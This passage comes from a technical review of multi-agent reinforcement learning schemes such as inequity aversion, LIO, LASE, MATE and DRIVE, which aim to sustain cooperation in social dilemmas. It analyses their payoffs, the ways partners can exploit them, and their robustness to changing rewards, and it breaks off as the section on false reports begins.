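Sources disagree about whether those fines reduce the punisher's own reward. Dong and colleagues (2021) write that they don't. Hughes and colleagues report in their appendix that the punisher loses 1 when a fine takes 50 from its target, and nothing when the attempt misses. The evidence favors the loss of 1, because the appendix is the first-hand description of the game and later studies that use the same two games, from 2022, 2023 and 2026, give the same figure.

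The difference matters because a selfish agent would lose by fining anyone, while an envious one can gain. Suppose the exploited player in the running example can impose such a fine. If it does nothing, it is 3 behind its partner and its utility is −3α. If it fines its partner, its payoff is −1 and its partner's is −47, which puts it 46 ahead with a utility of −1 − 46β. Without guilt (β = 0), the fine is worthwhile if the envy weight α is above 1/3. Strong guilt makes an agent reluctant to punish, because so large a fine leaves it far ahead. With a guilt weight of 0.5, α has to exceed 8.

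An envious agent gets this relief at once and keeps it for itself, so it has a reason to punish where other agents would free-ride. But each successful fine destroys 51 units of the group's reward, as much as 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues describe cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient, since the agents kept the apples growing but lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

They also tested whether the timing of the penalties matters by delivering them late. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, penalizing an agent when it overeats rather than when the apples run out. The result fits that account, but a late penalty also falls on whatever the agent is doing by then, which would probably make any penalty less useful.

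Three smaller games show the effects of guilt and envy separately. In these games, two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents gave away their own apples more often than selfish agents did, although this could only reduce their environment reward. Envious agents removed the apples of a neighbour who had started with twice as many, though they gained no apples themselves. Both motives made payoffs more equal, but envy did so by destroying reward.

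### Equality without more cleaning

Guilt still helps in Cleanup with a current algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues reran the method in October 2026 with PPO agents, eight times for each group size, using weights tuned on separate runs. The table gives the group's return and that of its poorest member.

| Agents | Group, plain PPO | Group, inequity aversion | Poorest, plain PPO | Poorest, inequity aversion |
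|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 820 | 48 | 216 |
| 5 | 248 | 964 | 5 | 96 |
| 7 | 313 | 345 | 5 | 11 |

The gains are large with three and five agents, but with seven the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, though they note that they haven't isolated the cause. That can't explain the seven-agent result in Cleanup, because the tuned envy weight there was zero. Another possible explanation is the critical share. If two agents clean, they make up 40% of a group of five but only 29% of a group of seven, so each of the others incurs less guilt for the same lead.

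The same study found that guilt has an upper limit in practice. Agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating. No tuning run with such a penalty produced any harvest, so tuning led to a weak one. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the running totals, which count only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner.

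Their remedy is self-referenced reward. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the prediction to the other agents' observations and actions, so it never needs to see their rewards. It also adds a look-ahead, its estimate of the future return from the other agent's position. With five agents in Cleanup, the group's return rose from 964 to 1,353 and the poorest agent's from 96 to 252. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

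The look-ahead may contribute less to the improvement than this suggests. With seven agents, the method's return was as high without it (1,069) as with it (1,006), and about three times that of ordinary inequity aversion in both cases. Without the look-ahead, the method differs from ordinary inequity aversion only in its use of predicted rewards, its short warm-up and its tuned weights, including a guilt weight of 0.1 instead of 0.03. The weights may therefore account for part of the improvement and part of the apparent effect of group size.

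The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with true rewards and no look-ahead earned 573, while agents with the look-ahead earned nothing, whether they used true or predicted rewards. The agents still predicted one another's rewards accurately, but each was now judging future rewards from a view of the map it might never have had, and reacting to reward gaps that didn't exist.

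In Escape Room, guilt alone was enough to sustain cooperation among five agents when three were needed at the lever. Ordinary inequity aversion reached the best possible return, 17, in all eight runs. The tuned guilt weight was 1, far higher than in Cleanup, but episodes last at most five steps, so reward gaps between agents have little time to build up. With ten agents, however, the group earned only 3.8 out of a possible 45.

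Even in the successful runs, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time. The running totals reset each episode, so an agent that left through the door last time carries no guilt into the next. Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger that carries over between episodes and reduces the gains of an agent that has been ahead. In the self-referenced version with five agents, every agent took turns at both roles, and the worst-off agent earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The group's return fell to about 77% of the best possible because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Too many or too few often went to the lever, about as often as if each had decided independently.

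Inequity aversion can also make payoffs more equal without increasing cleaning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. With inequity aversion, both agents became cleaners in three of ten runs, and in two of ten when the cleaning beam failed half the time. In most of the other runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other left it a share of the apples. Payoffs became more equal, but the pair cleaned no more than selfish agents did.

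Harvest poses a similar problem, since agents that strip the orchard together earn about the same. Wei, Ogura and colleagues report a single run per method there. Their inequity-averse agents had an equality score of 0.93 out of 1 and still ate nearly all the apples before the episode ended. Over training, the pair's return peaked early and then fell to a much lower level, as it did for selfish agents. At the peak, the agents may not yet have learned to gather apples fast enough to run out, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation collapsed.

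Their own method adds altruism, so that an agent also gains when others earn more. It values a pair of returns at

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on the agent's own return and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. Their agents in Cleanup used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the running example, exploiting a cooperator is then worth less than 0.01, being exploited about 0.5, and mutual cooperation still 2. Mutual defection is worth 1 and remains stable, but cooperating becomes the better choice once the partner cooperates more than 20% of the time, compared with 67% for a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy. Both agents learned to clean in six of ten runs in ordinary Cleanup and in nine of ten with the unreliable beam.

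The equality part keeps mutual defection stable here. If ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, and cooperating is better whatever the partner does. In the 2022 experiments, stronger altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly without adding to it. That fits the simple game, where guilt changes how a player values being ahead but doesn't make the player value the total payoff.

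Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead changed the rewards being compared. Each agent first multiplies every other agent's smoothed reward by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much that other agent's presence has changed what the first agent observes. An agent can therefore incur guilt even when everyone earns the same, as under mutual defection, where the ordinary penalty is zero. It incurs the most guilt towards agents that have had little effect on what it observes.

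In Cleanup with five PPO agents, impact-weighted guilt raised the average return to 663 in 2023, compared with 484 for selfish agents and 432 for ordinary guilt with a weight of 0.05. The agents still divided the work unevenly. In the recordings examined, one agent moved back and forth between the river and the orchard while the other four only gathered apples. Mohamed and colleagues later achieved an equal division of labour with self-referenced rewards.

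### When envy leads to fighting

In the 2018 Harvest experiments, fines took away a lot of reward but kept the apples growing. They failed to do so in the 2026 rerun, where Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents with the same fines. The group's average return was −1,935, while plain PPO agents, which strip the orchard early, earned 211.

The average combines two kinds of failure. Its 95% interval is ±4,576 over eight runs, as one run at about −15,500 and seven near zero would produce. A return of −15,500 takes at least 300 successful fines per episode, so the agents in that run must have fought almost constantly. In the other seven runs, the agents' restraint must have earned them little, since a group that harvested sustainably would have earned several hundred. Mohamed and colleagues say that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

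One possible cause is retaliation. A fine leaves its target about 50 behind everyone who wasn't fined. With the smoothing used by Demir and colleagues, this gap takes about 34 steps to shrink to 1. If the target is envious too, it loses reward at each of those steps and can reduce the loss by fining someone else. A lone envious agent among selfish ones can't start this chain, because the others have no reason to fine it back. But envy also helped in the 2018 study in groups with more than one envious agent, so retaliation can't be inevitable. The two studies differ in learning algorithm, map, group size and tuned weights.

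With nine agents, inequity aversion did worse still, at −12,818. But agents that gained when others earned more also fell, to −2,268, so envy isn't the only cause of destructive fining. A beam that destroys 51 units of reward is dangerous in a large group of learners, whatever their preferences. In the seven-agent game, the self-referenced version had a weaker envy weight and earned 271, slightly more than plain PPO, though its poorest agent earned almost nothing.

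### Agents with unequal prospects

Inequity aversion treats any difference in payoff as a sign that someone has defected. This is reasonable when all agents can earn the same. Demir and colleagues found that inequity aversion with tuned weights outperformed independent learning in the ordinary versions of the Coin Game and Harvest. They then studied what happens when agents differ.

Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison and the second player's earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence:

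| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still gains 1 by defecting. The second player is behind in all four outcomes, so it never incurs guilt. Defecting always narrows the gap by 3, so envy makes defection better for it by a further 3α. The first player is always ahead, and a guilt weight above 1/3 makes cooperating its best choice whatever the other does. Two agents with the same preferences would end up with the disadvantaged one defecting and the other cooperating. Neither would have a reason to change, even though in equal roles both would serve less time if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

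In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. They gave five agents a reward of 1.5 per apple and the other five 0.5. With an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The high earners appeared to harvest sustainably only because half the group had dropped out. When one group had a wider beam instead of higher rewards, inequity aversion raised returns above those of independent learners but widened the gap between the groups.

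Demir and colleagues changed the method in three ways. The first change rescales each agent's smoothed reward by the lowest and highest values it has had so far, so that its worst is 0 and its best is 1. In the prison example, mutual cooperation is then worth 0.67 to each player and mutual defection 0.33, which are the payoffs of the running example divided by 3. Gaps between rescaled rewards are never larger than 1, so the same weights have less effect. The second change multiplies the weights by a factor between 4 and 13.5 that depends on the type of agent. In Harvest, the factor is higher for agents with an advantage. The third change is that agents learn how others are doing only from the agents they can see, which also pass on what they know about the rest.

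Over ten runs, both agents in the unequal Coin Game learned to collect only their own coins with the combined method, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. In the unequal Harvest, low earners went back to gathering apples, and the agents used the beam less. The experiments test the three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. Someone also has to set the factor for each type of agent before training, which requires knowing which agents have the advantage. Demir and colleagues leave it to future work to learn these factors during training.

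## What happens when some agents do not use the scheme?

In most of the experiments so far, every agent used the same scheme. A designer rarely has that much control, and an agent that rewards others or feels guilt may meet partners that do neither. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that rational agents will exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally. It defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative.

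In Cleanup, players have a reason to defect even when everyone else cooperates. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), both people and the learning agents of Hughes and colleagues earned more by defecting among four cooperators than by cooperating as the fifth.

### When the payer is the exploiter

In 2020, Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LIO agent exploited its partner by defecting while rewarding it for cooperating, even though the agent that gives rewards might seem the likelier victim. The pair's combined reward settled near −3 per round, or 3 on the running example's scale, which is the total when one player defects and the other cooperates.

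Before payments, the LIO agent earned 3 and its partner 0. The partner's overall result also depends on the payments it received, which were not deducted from the LIO agent's reward. If they had been, a payment of 1.1 would still have left both agents better off than under mutual defection, but the LIO agent would have taken nine tenths of the gain. The partner can also end up with less than it started with, like the paid agent in the Escape Room that kept pulling the lever after payments no longer covered its loss.

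Yang and colleagues warn that agents with an incentive function still maximize their own rewards, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent an agent from misusing the function to exploit others. They suggest looking to research on reward tampering, where agents interfere with the process that produces reward. An agent can also use incentives to get a second agent to harm a third. Suppose an action by the second agent raises the first agent's reward by 2, lowers the second's by 1, and lowers the third's by 5. The first agent can induce the action by transferring 1.1 of its reward to the second, because neither agent's objective includes the third agent's loss.

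### Sharing in proportion to help

LASE, which Kong, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), is a gifting method designed with such partners in mind. At each step, a LASE agent gives each partner a share of its own reward that depends on how much the partner's latest action helped it. The share is

w = [Q(a) − Σ π̂(b)Q(b)] / [(N − 1)(max Q − min Q)].

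Here a is the action the partner took, and the sum runs over every action b it could have taken. Q(b) is the LASE agent's estimate of its own future return if the partner takes b and everyone else acts as they did. π̂(b) is the probability the LASE agent assigned to the partner choosing b, and N is the number of agents. The numerator is therefore the LASE agent's estimated return from the partner's actual action minus the return it expected. The denominator limits each partner's share to at most 1/(N − 1). If w is negative, the LASE agent gives the partner nothing.

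The agent has to estimate both Q and what a partner will do. It learns Q from its own environment reward. To predict the partner, it uses its own observation to guess what the partner sees, then works out what it would do itself in that position.

In the running example, a partner that cooperates receives a share of 1 − q̂, where q̂ is the predicted probability that it cooperates, and a partner that defects receives nothing. The share shrinks as the partner becomes more reliable, and a perfectly predictable helper gets nothing. Kong and colleagues compare this to the special pleasure people take in help from someone they had thought unkind.

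That limits how often two LASE agents cooperate. If both cooperate with probability x and predict each other accurately, each one's incentive to cooperate under the update rule in the study's appendix is 2 − 3x, so they settle into cooperating two thirds of the time. With the milder payoffs that Kong and colleagues used (R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2, P = 0), the same calculation gives 83%. Their trained agents, which also saw the previous round's moves, cooperated about 93% of the time.

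Groups of only LASE agents did well in larger games too. In four-agent Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and the other three shared the reward from their apples with it. With eight agents on a larger map, the group's return was 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity aversion and 1.3 for LIO.

### LASE among scripted and selfish partners

Kong and colleagues then put one LASE agent into Cleanup with three scripted partners: a cooperator that always cleaned, a defector that always went for apples, and an agent that moved at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share to the cooperator, a smaller one to the random agent and the smallest to the defector.

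The ranking is right, but it is odd given the formula. If the LASE agent had perfectly predicted a fully deterministic cooperator, every action would have been exactly as good as expected, and the cooperator's share would have been zero. Unless the script included some randomness, the cooperator received gifts because the predictions were imperfect.

In a harder test, one LASE agent trained with three selfish actor-critic learners. A group of four selfish learners earns almost nothing in this game. With the LASE agent present, one of the selfish agents learned to clean in return for gifts, while the other two and the LASE agent gathered apples.

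For comparison, Kong and colleagues trained an agent on the group's total reward alongside three selfish learners. It raised the group's return to a similar level, but only by doing all the cleaning itself, and it earned no reward of its own. The group's return alone would not have shown this difference between the two agents.

LASE did not eliminate free-riding. Two selfish learners ate apples that a third learner made possible by cleaning, but they neither cleaned nor shared. Only the LASE agent gave away reward, and with four agents it could give the cleaner at most a third of its reward. With eight, the limit would be a seventh, so a lone LASE agent would probably find it harder to keep a cleaner working. The eight-agent experiment did not test this, because all eight agents used LASE.

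### Can a partner game the assessment?

Conditional giving seems to solve the problem of exploitation, since a partner that stops helping stops receiving gifts. One clear strength of LASE is that it evaluates every action as it happens, so a partner can't earn gifts in a trial period and keep collecting them after it turns hostile.

But a partner can influence what the LASE agent expects it to do. The following figures are inferred from the formula, not reported in the study, and assume memoryless players in the running example and accurate predictions. The partner shares none of its reward, so the LASE agent learns to defect and earns 3 whenever the partner cooperates.

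| Selfish partner's behaviour | Rate of cooperation | LASE agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plans ahead to keep gifts large | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Learns by ordinary gradient steps | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary learner cooperates more often as long as the gift exceeds the loss of 1. But each increase makes it more predictable and its gifts smaller, until it earns no more than under mutual defection. A partner that anticipated this would cooperate only a third of the time, stay unpredictable, and take the whole gain. The steady cooperator does worst. The same rule can therefore leave either side exploited, depending on which one plans further ahead.

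Wrong estimates are not always harmful. If the LASE agent assumes that its partner cooperates half the time, it gives away half its reward whenever the partner cooperates. That gift is 1.5 when the LASE agent itself defects, and the partner learns to always cooperate. Kong and colleagues tried a version of this in their larger games by treating all of a partner's actions as equally likely. Performance fell only slightly, but giving rose by about a third in Cleanup and by more than half in the Coin Game.

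Errors that vary from step to step are a bigger worry. When Kong and colleagues let the agents use their partners' real observations instead of guesses, average giving fell by about 15% in Cleanup and 13% in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, the spread of the gifts over time was also less than a third as large, which means much of the variation had come from the guesses. They propose smoothing the estimates, which would reduce the noise. But a partner with a good record could then defect for a while before the gifts it received fell, a problem LASE now avoids.

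An agent assessing its partner can also mistake effort for help. The trained LIO agent came to reward cleaning shots that missed the waste, so it would have rewarded any partner that fired them, even one that never removed any waste. A partner might lie about its rewards, which is a problem for schemes that rely on agents' reports.

Punishment has a similar weakness. Tang and colleagues tested an APC agent in the public goods game and a stag hunt against scripted defectors, cooperators and random agents, and against PPO learners. At first, the agent often punished defectors and random agents but spared cooperators. It later punished less, either because the PPO learners had begun to cooperate or because punishment had no effect.

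Punishing a persistent defector less often lets the punisher keep more of its reward, but it also makes persistent defection more profitable. Under APC's formula, the chance of punishing a partner that never reforms falls to about one in ten after ten periods. In the public goods game, a lone punisher's fine of 0.7 outweighs the 0.4 gained by defecting only if it punishes more than 57% of the time. One failed period early on can lower the chance to 50%, below that threshold. The formula also reduces punishment for partners that are only slow to learn, because it can't distinguish them from partners that will never learn.

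### Answering defection with defection

Agents can also protect themselves by withdrawing cooperation, without using gifts or fines. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent that estimates how its partner will respond to each of its actions and values the outcome from the partner's position as well as its own. The agent's policy is cooperative if it adds the partner's value to its own and hostile if it subtracts it.

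On its own, the cooperative policy was easily exploited. Against a PPO learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it earned 0.7 per round and the PPO learner 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch to the hostile policy. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's actions are for it than cooperation would have been. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. With switching, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both agents were learning from scratch, whereas two PPO learners earned 2.

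The threshold can make deliberate defection profitable. Suppose that in the running example a partner can defect n times before the switch, and both players then defect for K rounds. The partner earns 3n + K over the cycle, compared with 2n + 2K for steady cooperation, so defecting earns more whenever n is greater than K. To deter this, the punishment has to last longer than the run of defections that triggers it.

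Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup where players can freeze each other for five rounds. The pair's return was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 when one agent could switch and 18 when that agent always cooperated. The ranges overlap across five runs, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner more than five times as often as two switching agents tried to freeze each other. This kind of retaliation has a drawback, because a frozen partner can't clean and each player needs the other's work.

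In 2019, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues tested reciprocity in groups of four "imitators" and one selfish learner (*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*). An imitator loses reward according to the squared difference between its own recent helpfulness and the selfish learner's. In one version, the imitator learns to measure helpfulness by how much each of the selfish learner's actions raises the imitator's expected return.

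The selfish agent learned to cooperate in both Cleanup and Harvest because the others soon copied whatever it did. In Cleanup, it led regular trips to the river, and several imitators followed. Eccles and colleagues then took a selfish agent trained this way and trained several copies of it together without imitators. The copies quickly unlearned cleaning, and their returns fell. The original agent had learned to clean because cleaning raised its own return when imitators were present, not because it had become more generous.

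Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave agents an extra reward for returning both help and harm. These agents also promoted cooperation while all the agents were still learning, and they needed no knowledge of their partners' learning rules.

Reciprocity can still erode from within, though. In the imitation model that Wolfe and Plotkin describe, tit-for-tat gives way to more generous strategies and then to unconditional cooperation, because forgiveness carries no penalty when nobody defects. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and cooperation collapses. In a long version of the running example, a defector earns about 3 per round from an unconditional cooperator and 1 from a tit-for-tat player, so it does better than the cooperators once more than half the population cooperates unconditionally.

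### How many selfish agents each scheme tolerated

The table shows the mixtures that these studies tested, which are not necessarily the most that each scheme could tolerate.

| Scheme | Year | Game | Agents with scheme | Selfish learners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy with fines | 2018 | Harvest | 1 | 4 | Apples last, but fines destroy much reward |
| Imitators | 2019 | Cleanup, Harvest | 4 | 1 | Selfish agent cooperates |
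| LIO | 2020 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | Selfish agent cooperates, LIO agent defects |
| LASE | 2024 | Cleanup | 1 | 3 | One selfish agent cleans |
| Group reward | 2024 | Cleanup | 1 | 3 | Group-reward agent does all the cleaning |
| Switching | 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | Both cooperate |

Guilt is left out because it worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. A guilty agent changes only its own behaviour, whereas an envious one can fine the others. The share of selfish agents a scheme can tolerate is a poor measure of success by itself. When three of the four agents were selfish and the fourth used the group reward, the group prospered, but the group-reward agent was the only one that got nothing.

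### Partners the agents have not met

In most of these tests, the agents had thousands of episodes to adjust to each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) instead trained agents to work out what kind of partner they faced within a single episode. Agents trained against a mix of other learners and randomly generated fixed strategies learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while those trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection.

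Other agents could exploit an agent's ability to adapt to strangers. In the study, new agents trained against a frozen agent that had learned to find the best response to any fixed strategy. They learned to extort it by taking more than an equal share of the gains while leaving it just enough that giving in was its best response. LIO's payer used payments to do much the same to an ordinary learner. When two of the extorting agents met, however, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, both within episodes and over further training, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

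## What happens when payoffs change or agents misreport?

A fixed gift or fine that suits one set of payoffs can be wrong for another. Many schemes also rely on agents to report honestly how well they are doing.

### A token of fixed size

In MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), by Phan and colleagues, agents exchange tokens after every step. Each agent checks whether its latest reward and prospects are at least as good as it expected. If they are, it sends each neighbour a token worth x as thanks. Each neighbour then checks whether its own reward plus the token meets its expectations, and replies with x if it does and −x if it doesn't. Each agent's total reward is its environment reward plus the largest token and the lowest reply it received. The tokens an agent sends are not subtracted from its own reward.

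Altmann and colleagues work out what this does to one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + 2x | S + x |
| Defect | T − x | P |

Two cooperators thank each other and accept each other's thanks. A defector thanks the partner it exploits, which keeps the token but replies with −x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does, if

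x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

In the running example the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be at least 1. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the token must be at least 10, so a fixed token of 1 is too small.

Smaller changes do less harm. If the payoffs are k times larger, the token stays at 1 and the partner cooperates with probability q, a switch to cooperating changes a player's payoff by

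q(3 − k) + (1 − q)(1 − k).

When payoffs double, the gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates, and the game becomes a kind of Stag Hunt. Agents that already cooperate more than half the time will go on cooperating. When payoffs more than triple, defecting is better whatever the partner does. At ten times the original payoffs, a player gets between 7 and 9 less by cooperating than by defecting.

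The table assumes that agents exchange no tokens after mutual defection. But if agents have come to expect a reward of 1, that reward doesn't fall short of their expectations, and two defectors could then send each other tokens under MATE's rule. The way agents form expectations can also affect whether they learn to cooperate. In 2024 tests on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that took their estimated future return into account learned to cooperate, while agents that only compared each reward with their past average ended in mutual defection.

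Tokens can also be too large. Phan and colleagues tried five values between 0.25 and 4 in the four-agent Coin Game, and only a token of 1 worked well. With smaller tokens, agents tended to defect. With larger ones, a single agent often "bribed" the other three to move away and collected the coins alone. The sender gives up none of its own reward to do this, and a large token outweighs almost any harm to the recipient. In Harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 all worked, but with a token of 4, agents near one another earned more by exchanging tokens than by gathering apples.

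Altmann and colleagues (2024) found that a token of 1 failed in a Coin Game with reduced rewards. Agents also cooperated less when their tokens differed in value, even if both values worked well when all agents used the same one. Their method, MEDIATE, therefore has each agent derive a token from its own estimates of future return, then agree on a common value with the others without revealing those estimates. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) also makes the token adjustable. Its agents share signals of improvement and penalize themselves when outcomes are unequal, and they outperformed MATE in a four-agent test.

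### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which Altmann and colleagues introduced in 2026, has no token to tune. An agent whose latest reward and prospects meet its expectations sends that reward to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour replies with its average reward in the current round of training minus the requester's reward. The requester adds the lowest reply it receives to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own.

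Suppose one player in the running example keeps exploiting the other. The exploiter sends 3. Its partner has averaged 0, so it replies with −3. The exploiter ends up with 3 − 3 = 0 and the partner with 0 + 3 = 3, so T and S have changed places:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Each player now learns from exactly what its partner earned in the game. Cooperating raises the partner's earnings by 2 whatever the partner does, or by 20 if payoffs are ten times larger, so the incentive scales with the payoffs.

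The full swap requires a partner that has been exploited all along. By the same formula, a single defection against a partner that has averaged 2 brings a reply of 2 − 3 = −1, which leaves the defector with 2, the same as it would get in that round by cooperating. A single cooperative move during mutual defection earns 2 after the exchange instead of 1. The formula therefore gives agents a clear reason to leave mutual defection but only a weak reason to avoid occasional defection once they cooperate. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky reward doesn't trigger a large transfer.

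### Four patterns of changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. With stable rewards, agents using DRIVE or MATE cooperated most in the Coin Games and Harvest, and DRIVE was competitive with the best methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

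They then multiplied every agent's rewards by a number that changed during training. The last column shows MATE's formula applied to their Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same greed and fear as the running example.

| Pattern | Multiplier | Smallest sufficient token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | Rises from 1 to 5 | Rises from 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | Falls from 1 to 0.02 | Falls from 1 to 0.02 |
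| Stepwise increase | 10, then 11, 12 and 13 | Rises from 10 to 13 |
| Damped oscillation | Swings between 0 and a shrinking peak | Never above 1 |

The methods fared as follows:

| Method | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|
| DRIVE | Little effect from the first three patterns, brief dips under the oscillation |
| LIO | Robust in the four-agent Coin Game, less cooperation elsewhere |
| MATE | Robust only in Harvest under the linear increase, otherwise less cooperation, sometimes below plain learning |
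| Inequity aversion | Affected in both Coin Games, where it never beat plain learning |
| Plain learning | Unaffected, but less cooperative than DRIVE |

DRIVE's dips came when the multiplier was close to zero, because all outcomes then gave nearly the same reward and there was briefly no dilemma. Plain learning was unaffected because all the agents learned from normalized returns. In each epoch, they subtracted the mean return and divided by the standard deviation, which removes any common multiplier or shift.

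The token formula gives a minimum size for the token but no maximum, so it explains only some of MATE's failures. MATE's token of 1 was too small under the two increasing payoff patterns, but cooperation also fell under exponential decay, where the token was more than large enough. In the short version of their study, Altmann and colleagues note that small payoffs can make fixed incentives too strong, which fits the bribery that Phan and colleagues saw with large tokens.

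LIO limits the reward an agent can give, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit was 3. Once payoffs have more than tripled, an agent loses more than 3 by cooperating, and no permitted reward makes up for the loss. This was true from the start of the stepwise pattern and after epoch 2,000 of the linear one. A higher limit would remove this obstacle, but not LIO's difficulties under the other two patterns.

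### Why inequity aversion failed

Changing payoffs can't explain the poor results of inequity aversion. Mutual cooperation is stable if the guilt weight is at least (T − R)/(T − S), as derived earlier, and this ratio stays at 1/3 when all payoffs grow tenfold. Inequity-averse agents also failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma before any payoffs changed.

The weights are a much better explanation. Altmann and colleagues used 0.05 for guilt and 5 for envy, following Hughes and colleagues. In a single round of the running example, a switch to cooperating then changes an agent's utility by

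−0.85q − 16(1 − q),

which is negative however often the partner cooperates. Smoothing rewards over time strengthens both weights. With the smoothing that Demir and colleagues used, a partner would still have to cooperate more than 99% of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game have no fines, so strong envy can only get in the way.

Multiplying all rewards by the same factor should affect inequity aversion no more than it affects DRIVE. The penalties in inequity aversion are weighted differences between rewards, so they grow tenfold when the rewards do, and normalization then removes the factor of ten. The changes that Altmann and colleagues report in the Coin Games must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs or a detail of the implementation. Their results show that these weights suit these games badly, but do not show that inequity aversion depends on the size of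 the payoffs.

### What the invariance proof covers

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE's incentives still hold after any change that multiplies all agents' rewards by the same positive number and adds the same constant. The constant cancels out of every reward difference, and the multiplier scales the exchanged amounts along with the rewards. Their proof excludes changes that cap rewards or depend on the state of the game.

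The proof also excludes changes that affect only some agents, although a faulty sensor, one of the motivating examples, would often cause such a change. Suppose one player's payoffs in the running example grow tenfold and its partner's stay the same. When both cooperate, they earn 20 and 2. If the high earner sends a request, it gets a reply of −18, as if it had exploited its partner. The agents might still cooperate, because each learns largely from what the other earns, but neither the proof nor the experiments show that they would.

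Adding or subtracting a constant from every payoff may also cause problems. The only such shift in the experiments was 0.001, which is far too small to test the effect, and the proof takes as given which agents send requests. An agent decides whether to send one by comparing its raw reward with its estimates of future return, which Altmann and colleagues train on normalized returns. If the code follows that description, subtracting a large constant from every payoff could make all rewards fall short of what those estimates predict. No agent would then send a request, and the agents would learn without peer rewards.

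Demir and colleagues handle unequal scales by rescaling each agent's rewards from 0 to 1, but this brings back the sensitivity to payoff size that ordinary inequity aversion avoids. In a single round, an exploiter's rescaled lead over its partner is always 1, but its gain from defecting rises from 1 to 10 when all payoffs are multiplied by ten. The guilt weight would therefore also have to be ten times larger to deter defection.

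Agents may also value the same things differently. Phan and colleagues note that MATE would then need individual token values and a way to convert between them. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup, with two of five agents valuing an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents that judged one another by their own reward models still divided returns more evenly than agents that saw true rewards, and the total return was similar. But under both methods, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they got about twice the return.

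### Silence and false reports

DRIVE can penalize a defector only if the defector sends a request. Altmann and colleagues examine what happens when agents depart from the protocol by not sending requests or in other ways.

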